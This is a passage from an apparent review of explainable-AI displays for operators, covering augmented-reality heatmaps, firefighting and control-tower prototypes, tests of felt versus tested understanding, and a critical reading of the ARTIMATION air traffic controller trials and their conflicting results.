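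Projecting a coarse heatmap into a room can create an error that a flat picture does not have. If a cell of the grid covers 3 degrees, it is about 5 centimetres wide at a distance of one metre. When the edge of a can runs through the middle of that cell, half of the red points land on the can and the other half land on the wall behind it. The two halves form one patch in a flat picture but are far apart in the room, so a user who steps aside sees a red patch on the wall, as if the model had responded to the wall.

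The heatmap takes longer to compute than the rest of the display and refreshes about four times a second, which is fast enough for groceries on a shelf. In Stanescu and colleagues' example, the user chose "beans", and the red points also appeared on a similar-looking can of pet food. On a cluttered desk, a detector for television remotes responded to the buttons of a game controller, though too weakly to report a remote there.

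After a live session, the user can review the saved points in place. The system groups camera positions that were within 15 centimetres and 15 degrees of one another, and arrows show the direction from which the camera saw each point. The user can then see, for example, that a false alarm occurred only from one side of the shelf. The user can also draw a virtual box around an object and name it so that the system can look for errors. The system projects this box into the camera picture and compares it with the box around each detection, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Two equal boxes offset by half their width score one third. A detection that overlaps well but has the wrong name counts as a misclassification.

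Comparing detections with labels is a better guide to errors than the red points because it doesn't depend on how reasonable the heatmap looks. But someone who knows the right answer has to label the objects beforehand, which an engineer preparing a system can do but an operator in the middle of a task usually can't. The system can also save the labelled pictures for retraining the network. In EASA's terms, most of this is development explainability.

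### Two studies with AI practitioners

Stanescu and colleagues first watched six people use the system, five of whom rated their machine-learning knowledge as advanced or expert. The participants tried it on the cluttered desk, then inspected a detector that sometimes failed to recognise salt or beans in a pantry. In interviews, they liked being able to look around objects and get immediate feedback, but complained about too many buttons and the weight of the headset. One person trusted the model more after learning why it failed, while another trusted it less after seeing it respond to things in the background. Four of the six didn't want a language model to add written explanations, mainly because of clutter and the risk of invented reasons.

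The second study compared situated heatmaps with heatmaps on recorded pictures. Its 16 participants all had experience with AI, and none had been in the first study. Each person used both displays, one for salt and the other for beans, in a balanced order. They wore the headset both times, and the recorded pictures appeared on a flat panel inside it.

| | Heatmaps in the room | Heatmaps on recorded pictures |
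|---|---|---|
| Average usability (0–100) | 74.83 | 78.67 |
| Average workload | 8.02 | 6.19 |
| Average trust | 3.59 | 3.72 |
| People who preferred it | 13 | 3 |

The differences in workload and preference were statistically significant, but those in usability and trust were not. Participants found the situated display more engaging, though not more practical. Among the components of workload, only effort still differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants familiar with augmented reality reported less workload and higher usability with the situated display, so training might reduce some of its disadvantages.

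Stanescu and colleagues conclude that the two displays were comparably usable and that augmented reality neither raised nor lowered trust, but 16 participants are too few to support those conclusions. With a sample that size, a test of this kind has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one. One person's answers may also be missing from the usability results. Individual scores on that questionnaire rise in steps of 2.5, so the reported averages of 78.67 and 74.83 are possible for 15 people but not for 16.

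The paper reports that participants understood the models better with the situated display, based on what they said in interviews. Neither study measured how well participants could predict what the detector would do with a new object, or how many of its faults they found with each display. One participant noticed that heat points appeared on every round object and concluded that the model relied on shape and size. This is a reasonable guess, and the study could have tested it by showing the detector a square can of salt.

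The preference is strong, but it is unclear which features drove it. The situated display was live and three-dimensional, responded to the wearer's movements, and had extra features such as the arrows, all of which the other display lacked. A third display, with a live heatmap on a flat video picture, would have shown how much of the appeal came from live feedback alone. No one used an ordinary monitor, so the study can't show that people would rather wear a headset than sit at a desk. One participant said "for speed and laziness I would prefer 2D", and another doubted that anyone could work for three hours in the headset. Speed and long shifts matter more in a control room than they did in this test.

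### Fire hazards seen through a headset

*Mixed Reality for Firefighting* (Panner, 2026), a master's-level thesis from TU Wien, is closer to operators' work. Panner built a prototype for fire-safety inspection and training, also on a Meta Quest 3. A neural network detects fire, smoke, extinguishers and alarm systems, and the headset marks them. The wearer can request a heatmap, which the system computes with EigenCAM or Grad-CAM++.

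In two rounds of testing, sixteen people looked for hazards with and without the system. In the 13 pairs of times that Panner could use, people were consistently faster without the system. They did not feel more aware of the situation on average when using it, and in the second round they reported a higher workload with it. Some said the explanations helped when they were correct, stable and easy to read in space, but often the system missed or mislabelled hazards, overlays disappeared or heatmaps arrived late.

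The study compared a person using the whole system with a person using none of it, so the headset, the detector, the heatmaps or all three could have caused the lost time. Measuring what the explanation contributed would have required a group that saw the marks without heatmaps. The study does show that a situated explanation can't make up for an unreliable detector, as Panner also concludes.

Participants trusted the explanations more than the detections, which is odd because an explanation of a wrong detection gives no reason to accept it. This trust is more worrying because EigenCAM draws the strongest common pattern in a layer's feature maps without using the class score. Its heatmap would be the same whether the network had labelled an object "fire" or "extinguisher". A bright patch over a flame might therefore look like a good reason for the label "fire" while containing no information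 about why the network assigned it.

### Boxes on a car's windscreen

A windscreen display can overlay information on objects without a headset. An automated car could show the driver at a glance which pedestrians it has detected by drawing a box around each one. This has an advantage over a picture on the dashboard because the driver has to look at the road anyway.

Boxes are harder to align with objects on the road than in a pantry. If the display's image floats 7.5 metres ahead and a pedestrian is 40 metres away, a driver who leans 10 centimetres to one side sees the box slide about 43 centimetres off the pedestrian, unless the car tracks the driver's head. Movement between updates adds another error. If heatmaps arrive four times a second, as in the system by Stanescu and colleagues, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 3.5 metres between them. A cyclist crossing at 5 metres a second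 moves more than a metre in that time, so the red points would be on the road behind the bicycle. Plain boxes need less computation, so they can follow moving objects more closely.

However, a box shows only that the car has detected a pedestrian, not why it classified the shape as a person or whether it will brake. To explain braking, the display could highlight the object that contributed most to the decision. Stanescu and colleagues describe an experiment by de Heuvel and co-authors (2025) that did this for a robot in virtual reality, colouring whole objects by their attribution scores. People became better at understanding and predicting what the robot would do, although their trust did not rise significantly. This result is more relevant than a preference for one display, because prediction tests understanding. But in a virtual world the computer has every object's exact position, which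 a car has to estimate from its sensors.

The hardest case for a driver is a pedestrian the car has failed to detect. A display that draws boxes around detections shows nothing there, so the driver has to notice that a box is missing. The boxes around everything else may even draw the driver's eyes away from that person. A useful trial of such displays would therefore include undetected pedestrians and measure how soon drivers brake. Measuring how quickly drivers look at marked pedestrians would mostly test how well the display draws attention to pedestrians the car has already detected.

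### Labels in a control tower

Tower controllers watch the runway through the window and look down at screens for identities, positions and weather. Augmented reality can put some of that information in their line of sight. *Towards a Digital Control Tower* (Bagassi, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) describes validation exercises for the European project Digital Technologies for Tower, which combined three functions in simulated towers: tracking labels that follow aircraft, air gestures that let the controller give commands by hand, and attention guidance that directs the controller to critical events.

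The exercises aimed to show that controllers could keep their heads up for longer, even in poor visibility, and react sooner to critical situations, with less workload and better situation awareness. A label beside an aircraft could help because it saves the controller a look at a screen and, in fog, marks the position of an aircraft the controller can't see.

None of these reasons applies to an explanation of a model. A tracking label shows traffic data, such as an aircraft's identity, that the controller already needs and would otherwise look up. A heatmap on the same aircraft would show which parts of the camera picture raised a score. It would not save the controller a look at another screen, and it would add one more thing to interpret. Even if labels saved several seconds per aircraft, that would not show whether controllers understand a model's errors or reject its bad advice.

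Attention guidance comes closer to explaining a model, because a learned model could select the event to highlight for the controller, but the cue is still only the model's output. An explanation would add the reason for the selection, for example that a vehicle is moving towards a runway on which an aircraft is about to land. To measure the benefit of adding reasons, a trial would have to give all controllers the same headset, labels and cues, but give only half of them the reasons. Remote towers, where controllers watch camera pictures on large screens, could run the same comparison without headsets. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes the final validation of TRUSTY, ARTIMATION's successor, which took place in a simulated remote tower in March 2025.

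### ARTIMATION's headsets

ARTIMATION does not seem to supply the missing evidence from air traffic control. CORDIS's article on building trust describes users following explanations through headsets, which readers could take to mean that controllers tested virtual or augmented reality.

Hurter and colleagues report that participants in the trial on conflict resolution saw the explanations on a control screen. The EEG headset they wore recorded electrical activity in the brain and did not display anything.

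CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's second-year report, lists evaluating the explanations with virtual reality and a brain-computer interface among the technical objectives. However, its description of the validation, in which 21 people tested the conflict tool in person and nine took part in an offline validation of the delay tool, doesn't mention virtual reality.

The article appeared while user tests were still under way, and it describes brain-computer interfaces in virtual reality as a future possibility, so its sentence about headsets may refer to a prototype or an intention. The sentence may also reflect a misunderstanding of the EEG headset, although nothing in the article confirms this.

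CORDIS lists 14 deliverables and nine publications for ARTIMATION. None of their titles refers to an immersive test, although the deliverables include a validation plan, a validation report and a final report on results. The validation report could still contain details, but the copy on the research archive Zenodo, *D6.2 Validation report* (2022), is restricted to users with permission. Neither the second-year report nor the published trial describes an immersive test with controllers, so ARTIMATION should not count as evidence that headsets help controllers understand a model.

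## Understanding a model and feeling that one understands it

The people who preferred situated heatmaps to recorded pictures were never tested on whether they could predict what the detector would do. Liking a display, felt understanding and tested understanding are three different things. Felt understanding is a person's own rating of how well they understand a model. Tested understanding is measured by performance, such as predicting the model's output or spotting its errors. A controller can enjoy using a display and rate their understanding at 5 out of 5, yet be unable to predict what the tool will propose next.

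Felt understanding is easy to measure with ratings, and it may have effects of its own. When Truss and colleagues added generated text to explanation charts, the people with the least previous exposure to such explanations gained the most, and they were presumably also the least able to notice an error in the text. A statistical analysis suggested that trust rose partly because of felt understanding. The experiment did not test what people knew about the models, so the extra trust may have been based on little real knowledge.

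### Four tests and a sample question for each

The delay model and the converging aircraft from earlier sections can supply the questions.

| Test | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for a new case | There is a storm and the inbound aircraft is on time. What delay will the model predict? | 16 minutes |
| Predict the effect of a change | The model predicted 40 minutes for a late aircraft in a storm. What will it predict if the storm clears? | 22 minutes |
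| Spot an error | The model predicts 22 minutes in clear weather, but the inbound aircraft arrived on time. Is the prediction sound? | No, the model has an outdated input and should predict 10 |
| Freeze the simulation | The screen goes blank. Which aircraft will the northbound one meet if nobody acts, and when? | The westbound one, in five minutes |

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines *forward simulation* as predicting a new output and *counterfactual simulation* as predicting the effect of a change. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) reverses the counterfactual task by having people change one input so that the model gives a different output. For the delay model's warning, either clearing the storm or having the aircraft arrive on time would be a correct answer.

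*CoAX* (2026) treats being able to predict a model as a prerequisite for working well with it, and so tests prediction before decisions. That order is sensible for research, but operators in a control room do not always need to predict a model to work well with it. For example, a controller with a solution-space display can reject an unsafe turn without being able to predict the tool's output.

Researchers can test situation awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screen so the controller can't read off the answers, and asking the controller about the situation. Better answers show that a display has helped the controller follow the situation, which may matter more for safety than understanding the model. But a controller could answer the same questions with the tool switched off, so the test can't show whether they understand the tool.

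Prediction tests have a similar problem if the explanation stays on the screen. If a Shapley chart for the delay model starts at 10 minutes and adds bars of 12 and 18, participants can get the model's prediction of 40 minutes by adding the numbers, without understanding the model. If the researcher hides the chart, they have to use what they learned about the model.

Guessing also makes raw scores hard to compare. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), which tested explanations of recommendations for groups, people scored highest at detecting errors. However, those questions had two possible answers and the others had at least four. If people guess whenever they don't know, the share of answers they really know is

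$$k = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

where p is the share of correct answers and c is the share that guessing alone would get right. A score of 60 per cent then means that people knew 20 per cent of the answers if there were two options, and 47 per cent if there were four.

Predicting the effect of a change was difficult in that study. People without an explanation took 113 seconds on average, compared with 52 seconds to predict an output and 37 to detect an error. Neither a text explanation nor a graph made them noticeably faster. A controller has no time to answer such a question during a conflict, so it belongs in training or in an assessment before the tool enters service.

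### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people overestimate how well they understand a bicycle until they have to explain how it works. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people rated their knowledge of devices and natural phenomena lower after they had to explain them or apply what they knew. The effect is weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, probably because people can easily check whether they know them. One proposed cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they also know how the parts work together.

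Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, suspected that Shapley values would produce this illusion, because they name a model's inputs and hide how the inputs interact. They asked people to act as private lenders and study a table of 16 loan requests. A random forest had predicted each borrower's risk of default, and red or blue shading showed how much each entry had raised or lowered the prediction. Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, worked with a moderator on a video call. Another 107, almost all graduates, took part online without one. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages:

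| Stage | Average with a moderator | Average online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants answered eight prediction questions. In six, they predicted which of five risk ranges the model would assign to a borrower, and in the other two, which of three borrowers it would rate as most or least risky. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66.

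Explaining the model significantly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding in the moderated group but not online, where people wrote for about seven minutes, compared with eleven in the moderated group. Online ratings fell only after people saw how badly they had done, to below their level before the explanations. This drop is weaker evidence of an illusion, since doing badly on any hard test might lower people's ratings. Everyone saw the explanations before answering the questions, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved prediction.

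Ratings can also understate what people have learned. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding the same before and after seeing explanations, but said in conversation that they understood more. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they judged themselves by a stricter standard the second time.

### Do visual explanations help people predict a model?

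Early experiments gave mixed results. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested whether heatmaps helped people predict how a network would classify images. People were right 60.7 per cent of the time with heatmaps and 55.1 per cent without, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites other experiments in which attributions and counterfactuals helped, and work by Hase and Bansal in which only LIME on tabular data did. In another study it covers, forward simulation missed differences between explanations that a different task revealed, which is a good reason to use more than one test.

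Two experiments from 2026 give more detail, though neither involved trained operators. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices online with a model's help. One group saw no explanation. The others saw importance scores, a single counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of input values that would change the prediction. For example, an interval might show that the model would predict a higher price for any floor area between 120 and 150 square metres.

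In the first part, people saw the model's prediction and estimated the true price. Those shown intervals made significantly smaller errors than those given no explanation, which the researchers describe as better understanding of the model. In the second part, people saw only a description of the house and estimated what the model would predict. None of the explanations made a significant difference.

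The second part is the better test of understanding, because in the first a person could reduce their error just by staying close to the prediction on the screen. The interval group may well have done this, since in a third part its members let the model decide significantly more often than the group without explanations did. People also tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the model.

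Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested what happens when a heatmap highlights the wrong place. They recruited 200 graduates online and showed them curves with many bumps. A simulated AI sorted each curve into class A if a particular stretch contained a peak and class B if it contained a valley. The heatmap highlighted part of the curve without indicating its class. Each group saw heatmaps that overlapped the decisive stretch to a different degree. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more without it.

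| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50 per cent of predictions right, so heatmaps that were off by 30 per cent were almost useless. The difference between 85 and 100 per cent overlap was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 predictions right, and only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out what the AI was doing, or found the rule hard to put into words.

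Felt understanding fell much less than it should have, given the scores. With perfect heatmaps, 59 per cent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55 per cent overlap, 37 per cent still agreed, although their group scored barely better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect, and in most cases hardly at all when they weren't. This is a serious problem for operators, who can't see whether a heatmap is correct, because their ratings would be least informative when the explanation is wrong.

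The study had no group without heatmaps, so it doesn't measure how much a perfect heatmap adds. It does show that a faithful explanation is not enough for many people, at least with a short training session and unfamiliar curves.

Better understanding might still lead to better decisions, even if few experiments can detect the effect directly. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people given no help (4,589 participants), but explanations added little to the advice alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

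The relevant comparison for a controller is with advice alone, because the controller will see the tool's proposal with or without an explanation. But Haag measured decisions, so the small gain could mean that explanations rarely improve understanding or that better understanding rarely changes a decision.

### What carries over to trained operators

Trained operators took part in two other sets of experiments, on displays that make automation more transparent. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The thesis that includes this experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness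 and task performance but not mental workload. It concludes that operators should be able to see an autonomous system's reasoning.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three studies with licensed crews in full-scale simulators of nuclear power plants. In the first two, crews appeared to perform better with displays that showed what interlocks, controllers and protection systems were doing. The paper draws this conclusion only for automation of individual components, not for the third study, in which automation ran whole procedures.

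These results are encouraging for displays that show what a system is doing and plans to do. They are much less informative about heatmaps for neural networks because, unlike an interlock, a network has no written rule that a designer could display. Neither set of results shows whether operators can predict a learned model's behavior from its attributions.

The exact scores from students and crowd workers are unlikely to carry over to operators. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested 96 people with a classifier of handwritten digits and found that responses to explanations changed greatly when the digits came from an unfamiliar script. Baer and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which nobody could use prior knowledge, whereas controllers know their traffic well and may use the same tool for months.

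The gap between felt and tested understanding probably carries over to air traffic controllers. The illusion of explanatory depth affects almost everyone, and air traffic control training doesn't teach how Shapley values divide an interaction. More effort may not close the gap. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, the moderated group spent two and a half times as long exploring the explanations as the online group, but answered only 0.19 more questions correctly on average.

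Expertise also makes it harder to test whether operators understand a tool. A controller can predict the tool's proposal by asking "what would I do?" If the tool proposes what experienced controllers would do in 18 of 20 situations, a controller can score 90 per cent this way without knowing anything about the tool. Only the other two situations would show whether the controller understands it. A test for operators therefore needs many cases in which the tool does something a good controller wouldn't, even if such cases are rare in service.

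### Reverse Mapping

Most of these experiments wait until the end to find out what people have misunderstood. Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations*, try to correct misreadings while the person is still looking at the display. Their prototype explains a model that predicts the progression of diabetes, and works as follows:

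1. The user looks at a chart of SHAP attributions for many patients and types what they think it shows.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, classifies the statement as reading a value, describing a correlation or comparing inputs. It then fills in a template, and the user completes anything missing from menus.
3. The system highlights the relevant parts of the original chart and fades the rest.
4. If another kind of chart would suit the statement better, the system adds one.

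In one example, a user looks at a scatterplot and writes that blood pressure contributes to increased progression in most patients. The system turns this into the testable claim that more patients have a positive attribution for blood pressure than a negative one. It then draws the two groups side by side, and the user can see that the negative group is larger.

Twenty-five people tried the prototype online without supervision. Before using it, 44 per cent said they could interpret the statements from the original charts. Afterwards, 84 per cent called the additions very helpful. These figures measure whether people felt they understood the statements or liked the additions. The evaluation also included incorrect statements, and when people had missed an error using the original chart, they found it 56 per cent of the time after seeing the additions.

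That last figure does measure performance, but no comparison group looked at the original chart again. A second look alone might have revealed some of the errors, and seeing a new chart might have hinted that something was wrong. The test also measured how well people read a chart, not how well they could predict the model's behavior, so someone could correct every misreading and still be misled by unfaithful attributions. Three people who used the prototype in supervised sessions said it encouraged careful thinking, but they sometimes couldn't see how a new chart related to their statement.

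For operators, the method would fit best in training. A trainee could write "the tool always turns the faster aircraft" and immediately see the cases where it didn't. An instructor would learn which misconceptions are common, something a rating out of 5 can't show.

### Ratings rise, accuracy stays the same

Suppose a supplier tests a new display for the tool that proposes turns. Thirty controllers use the tool with the display and 30 without it. Each then predicts whether the tool will turn an aircraft left or right in 20 new situations. On average, the controllers rate their understanding of the tool at 3 out of 5 without the display and 4 with it, but both groups predict 60 per cent of the turns correctly.

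A safety assessor may conclude that controllers feel they understand the tool better with the display, but can't accept the supplier's claim that they actually do, and shouldn't relax any other safeguard because of that claim.

The trial also has not shown that the display makes no difference. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the display's effect runs from about 8 points worse to 8 points better. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would take about 190 controllers in each group. Testing every controller both with and without the display, using different situations each time, could reduce that number considerably.

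The 60 per cent itself may mean very little. If the tool turned right in 12 of the 20 situations, a controller who always answered "right" would get the same score. The average could also hide a dangerous change. Suppose the tool's proposal was good in 16 situations and bad in 4:

| | Good proposals predicted | Bad proposals predicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display | 9 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 12 of 20 |
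| With the display | 11 of 16 | 1 of 4 | 12 of 20 |

The total is the same, but controllers with the display are worse at anticipating the tool's mistakes. The assessor should therefore ask for results by type of case and for a second kind of test, such as predicting the effect of a change.

It would also help to know how confident the controllers were in each prediction, as a percentage, because a rating of 4 out of 5 can't be compared directly with a score of 60 per cent. If average confidence rose from 62 to 78 per cent while accuracy stayed at 60, overconfidence would have grown from 2 points to 18. Finding out whether that would lead controllers to accept more bad turns would require a trial in which the tool sometimes gives wrong advice.

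## Trials with air traffic controllers

The most direct evidence on how controllers respond to visual explanations comes from ARTIMATION's trial of its conflict-resolution tool. According to CORDIS, the project ran its tests between July and October 2022. The conflict-resolution trial took place in a simulated control room at ENAC in Toulouse, where controllers and students tried three displays: the proposed solution alone (which the project called the "black box"), the heat map and the storyboard. Two papers report conflicting results from the same 21 participants on whether they preferred to use the heat map or the proposed solution alone.

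### How the trial worked

Hurter and colleagues published the first of these papers in 2024. Their methods section lists 11 experts and 10 students, but their abstract lists 10 experts and 11 students. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, also count 11 experts, so the methods section is probably correct. The experts were 34 to 51 years old and averaged 15 years' experience. Seven were instructors at ENAC, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students, aged 20 to 26, had almost finished their course and were about to join control centres.

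The researchers used a traffic recording from 2016 in a fictitious training sector and altered it so that aircraft came into conflict. They made some conflicts harder by adding aircraft or changing the surrounding traffic, and checked the difficulty with three controllers. Each scenario had four steps:

1. The participant watched a 45-second video of the traffic.
2. The screen showed one of the three displays for up to 60 seconds. After 30 seconds, the participant could move on.
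3. The participant drew the solution they would give.
4. The participant rated, from 1 to 5, how easy the proposed solution was to understand and how well they understood why the system had generated it. They also said whether they agreed with it.

Participants saw three scenarios with each display. The first was a warm-up, and the other two supplied the data. The order of the displays and the scenarios paired with each varied between participants, so that fatigue or practice would not favour one display. After using each display, participants rated how usable it was, how confident they felt with it, whether it improved their situation awareness and their work, and whether they would like to use it in future. They also wore an electroencephalography (EEG) headset.

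Besides the routes and orders, the black box showed the smallest distance between the aircraft, in orange if it was below 7 nautical miles. The trial therefore measured what the heat map and the storyboard added to a display that was already fairly informative.

### Ratings of the three displays

Hurter and colleagues give these averages, among others, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

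| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy scenarios) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard scenarios) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system generated it (easy scenarios) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the system generated it (hard scenarios) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
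| The tool improved my situation awareness | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I would want to keep using it | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |
| I like the new interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

The researchers merged the two questions about understanding because people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly. On the merged measure, people understood the system's output better with the black box than with the storyboard (p = 0.030). They also merged the questions about future use and liking into a measure of acceptability. The black box was more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) and the storyboard (p < 0.001), and more usable than the storyboard (p = 0.049). Trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

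An explanation is meant to tell people why the system made its proposal, and on that question the three displays have almost identical averages. Merging the questions about understanding hides this result. The black box did better only on how easy the solution was to understand, which is unsurprising because it had the least to read. If the table is right, the heat map and the storyboard did not even make participants feel that they understood the reasons better.

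The table may not be right. Hurter and colleagues give different figures in their text for understanding how the system generated its advice. Experts averaged 4.0 with the black box, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard, and students averaged 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. In the table, the storyboard averages 3.83 across easy and hard scenarios. This is higher than either group's average in the text, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same answers.

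The arithmetic is also a problem. If 21 people answer a question with whole numbers, their average is a whole number divided by 21, but 43 of the 45 averages in the paper's two tables are whole numbers divided by nine. For example, 4.56 is 41/9, while the nearest averages that 21 people could produce are 4.52 and 4.57. The exceptions are 2.23 and 3.52, and the first may be a misprint for 2.22.

The tables therefore seem to contain nine people's answers. These can't come from ARTIMATION's test of its delay tool, which also had nine participants, because the questions are about solving conflicts. The researchers may have made the tables from an interim set of answers. They say the statistical tests cover the whole sample, which may well be true, but the averages in the tables can't confirm it.

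### What experts and students preferred

Students gave higher ratings than experts for understanding (p = 0.018), trust (p = 0.009), usability and acceptability (both p < 0.001). Experts rated the black box significantly more acceptable than either of the other displays, while students' ratings did not differ significantly between displays. With only ten students, however, such a comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, so the test may have missed smaller preferences.

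The results were clearer in the interviews after the trial, where all 11 experts preferred the black box. Six students also preferred it, three preferred the heat map and one preferred the storyboard. Hurter and colleagues write that students "generally favoured" the heat map, but by their own count twice as many students preferred the black box.

Experts said the black box was straightforward and let them decide faster. It resembled the tools they already used and left the rest of the radar picture visible, whereas the heat map could cover important information. Students who liked the heat map found it attractive and said it let them work out their own solution, for instance one that avoided turbulence the algorithm did not account for. One controller found a coloured area easier to remember than a number of degrees.

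Most participants saw little use for the tool when only two aircraft were in conflict. They thought the black box could help with three or more, but considered the heat map and the storyboard less useful in complex situations. Explanations are therefore of little use during live control, because controllers don't need advice on simple conflicts and don't have time to read the reasons for it in complex ones. Many participants wanted the tools to be available on demand.

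Experts compared the tool's advice with their own solution and assumed that theirs was better unless the tool proved otherwise. Students gave both solutions equal weight and were more likely to doubt themselves when the two differed. One controller said he would hesitate to accept a solution other than his own because he might not be able to recover quickly if something went wrong. The students' higher ratings may therefore reflect deference to the tool as much as better understanding of it.

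The experts' main argument for the black box was speed, which the trial didn't test. Participants had to look at each display for at least 30 seconds, even if they understood it sooner. Neither paper reports how long they kept each display open after that.

### Two measures of brain activity

The headset had eight electrodes, five at the front of the head and three further back. Cartocci and colleagues used the strength of the recorded brain rhythms in particular frequency bands to calculate an index of workload and an index of acceptance.

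The alpha and theta bands differ slightly from person to person, so each participant first sat with closed eyes for a minute, which makes the alpha rhythm easy to find. If a person's alpha rhythm peaks at f hertz, the alpha band runs from f − 2 to f + 2 and the theta band from f − 6 to f − 2. For someone with a peak at 10 hertz, alpha is 8 to 12 hertz and theta is 4 to 8.

Theta at the front of the head tends to rise with mental effort, while alpha further back tends to fall. The workload index divides one by the other:

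$$WL = \frac{\theta_{\text{frontal}}}{\alpha_{\text{parietal}}}$$

If theta has a strength of 6 and alpha a strength of 4, the index is 1.5. If a harder task raises theta to 7 and lowers alpha to 3.5, the index rises to 2.

The index would fall if a display made the proposal easier to check, but it would probably also fall if the controller stopped checking, so a lower value is not necessarily an improvement.

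The acceptance index, also called approach–withdrawal, compares alpha on the two sides of the forehead:

$$AW = \alpha_{\text{right}} - \alpha_{\text{left}}$$

Strong alpha waves usually mean the brain area underneath is less active. A positive value therefore suggests more activity on the left, which some theories of emotion associate with being drawn towards something. At best, the index shows that a person is attracted to what they see, not that they have judged the advice to be safe.

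In the 2024 paper, the students' acceptance index was highest with the heat map (p = 0.07 against the storyboard and p = 0.1 against the black box). The experts' index was higher with the storyboard than with the black box (p = 0.088), although none of them preferred the storyboard when asked. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index reflects an instinctive reaction, while the interview answers reflect longer thought about how the tool would work in practice and the experts' familiarity with simpler displays.

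None of these differences is statistically significant, so they may need no explanation. Three pairs of displays and two groups make six comparisons. If the displays made no difference and the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.1 nearly half the time.

### A second paper with the opposite result

*Brain Informatics* accepted the paper by Cartocci and colleagues in November 2025. It compares only the black box and the heat map and does not mention the storyboard. These are its results for the effect of the display:

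| Measure | Reported result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EEG workload | Lower with the heat map | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use | Higher with the heat map | 0.048 |
| EEG acceptance | Possibly higher with the heat map | 0.070 |
| Expected effect on work performance | No significant difference | 0.620 |

The result for willingness conflicts directly with the 2024 paper. Cartocci and colleagues measured willingness with two statements, one about wanting to use the tool in future and the other about liking its interface. Hurter and colleagues had used the same two statements to measure acceptability and found that the black box did better. The papers share many authors, and the later one cites the earlier one but doesn't discuss the contradiction.

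Two differences between the analyses don't explain the discrepancy in the willingness ratings. The 2024 analysis included a third display, the storyboard, but leaving it out could change only the p-value for the other two, not which of them had the higher average. Cartocci and colleagues report two scenarios per display, including the warm-up, while Hurter and colleagues report three. Using fewer scenarios could change the EEG results but not the willingness ratings, because participants gave those only once per display, after all of its scenarios.

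Swapped labels for the two displays could explain the reversal, because a swap would reverse the preference without changing the difference between students and experts. Neither paper contains evidence that this happened. A reversed rating scale would not fit, because it would have made the experts more willing than the students, and both papers report that students were more willing. The nine-person averages in the 2024 tables suggest instead that the papers may have used different sets of answers.

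The statistics in the later paper don't show which display scored higher. Its tables give sums of squares, which measure how much of the variation comes from each source and would be the same whichever display had scored higher. Neither the tables nor the appendix, which reproduces the questionnaires, gives average ratings, so only the text and the plots indicate the direction of the difference. Cartocci and colleagues say that the data are available in the project's archive on Zenodo. Someone with the answers from all 21 people could resolve the contradiction by calculating the average rating for each display.

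For now, the 2024 result is more credible because it agrees with the interviews, in which 17 of the 21 participants preferred the black box. Cartocci and colleagues also write in their summary of the interviews that the experts favoured it.

### How large the workload effect is

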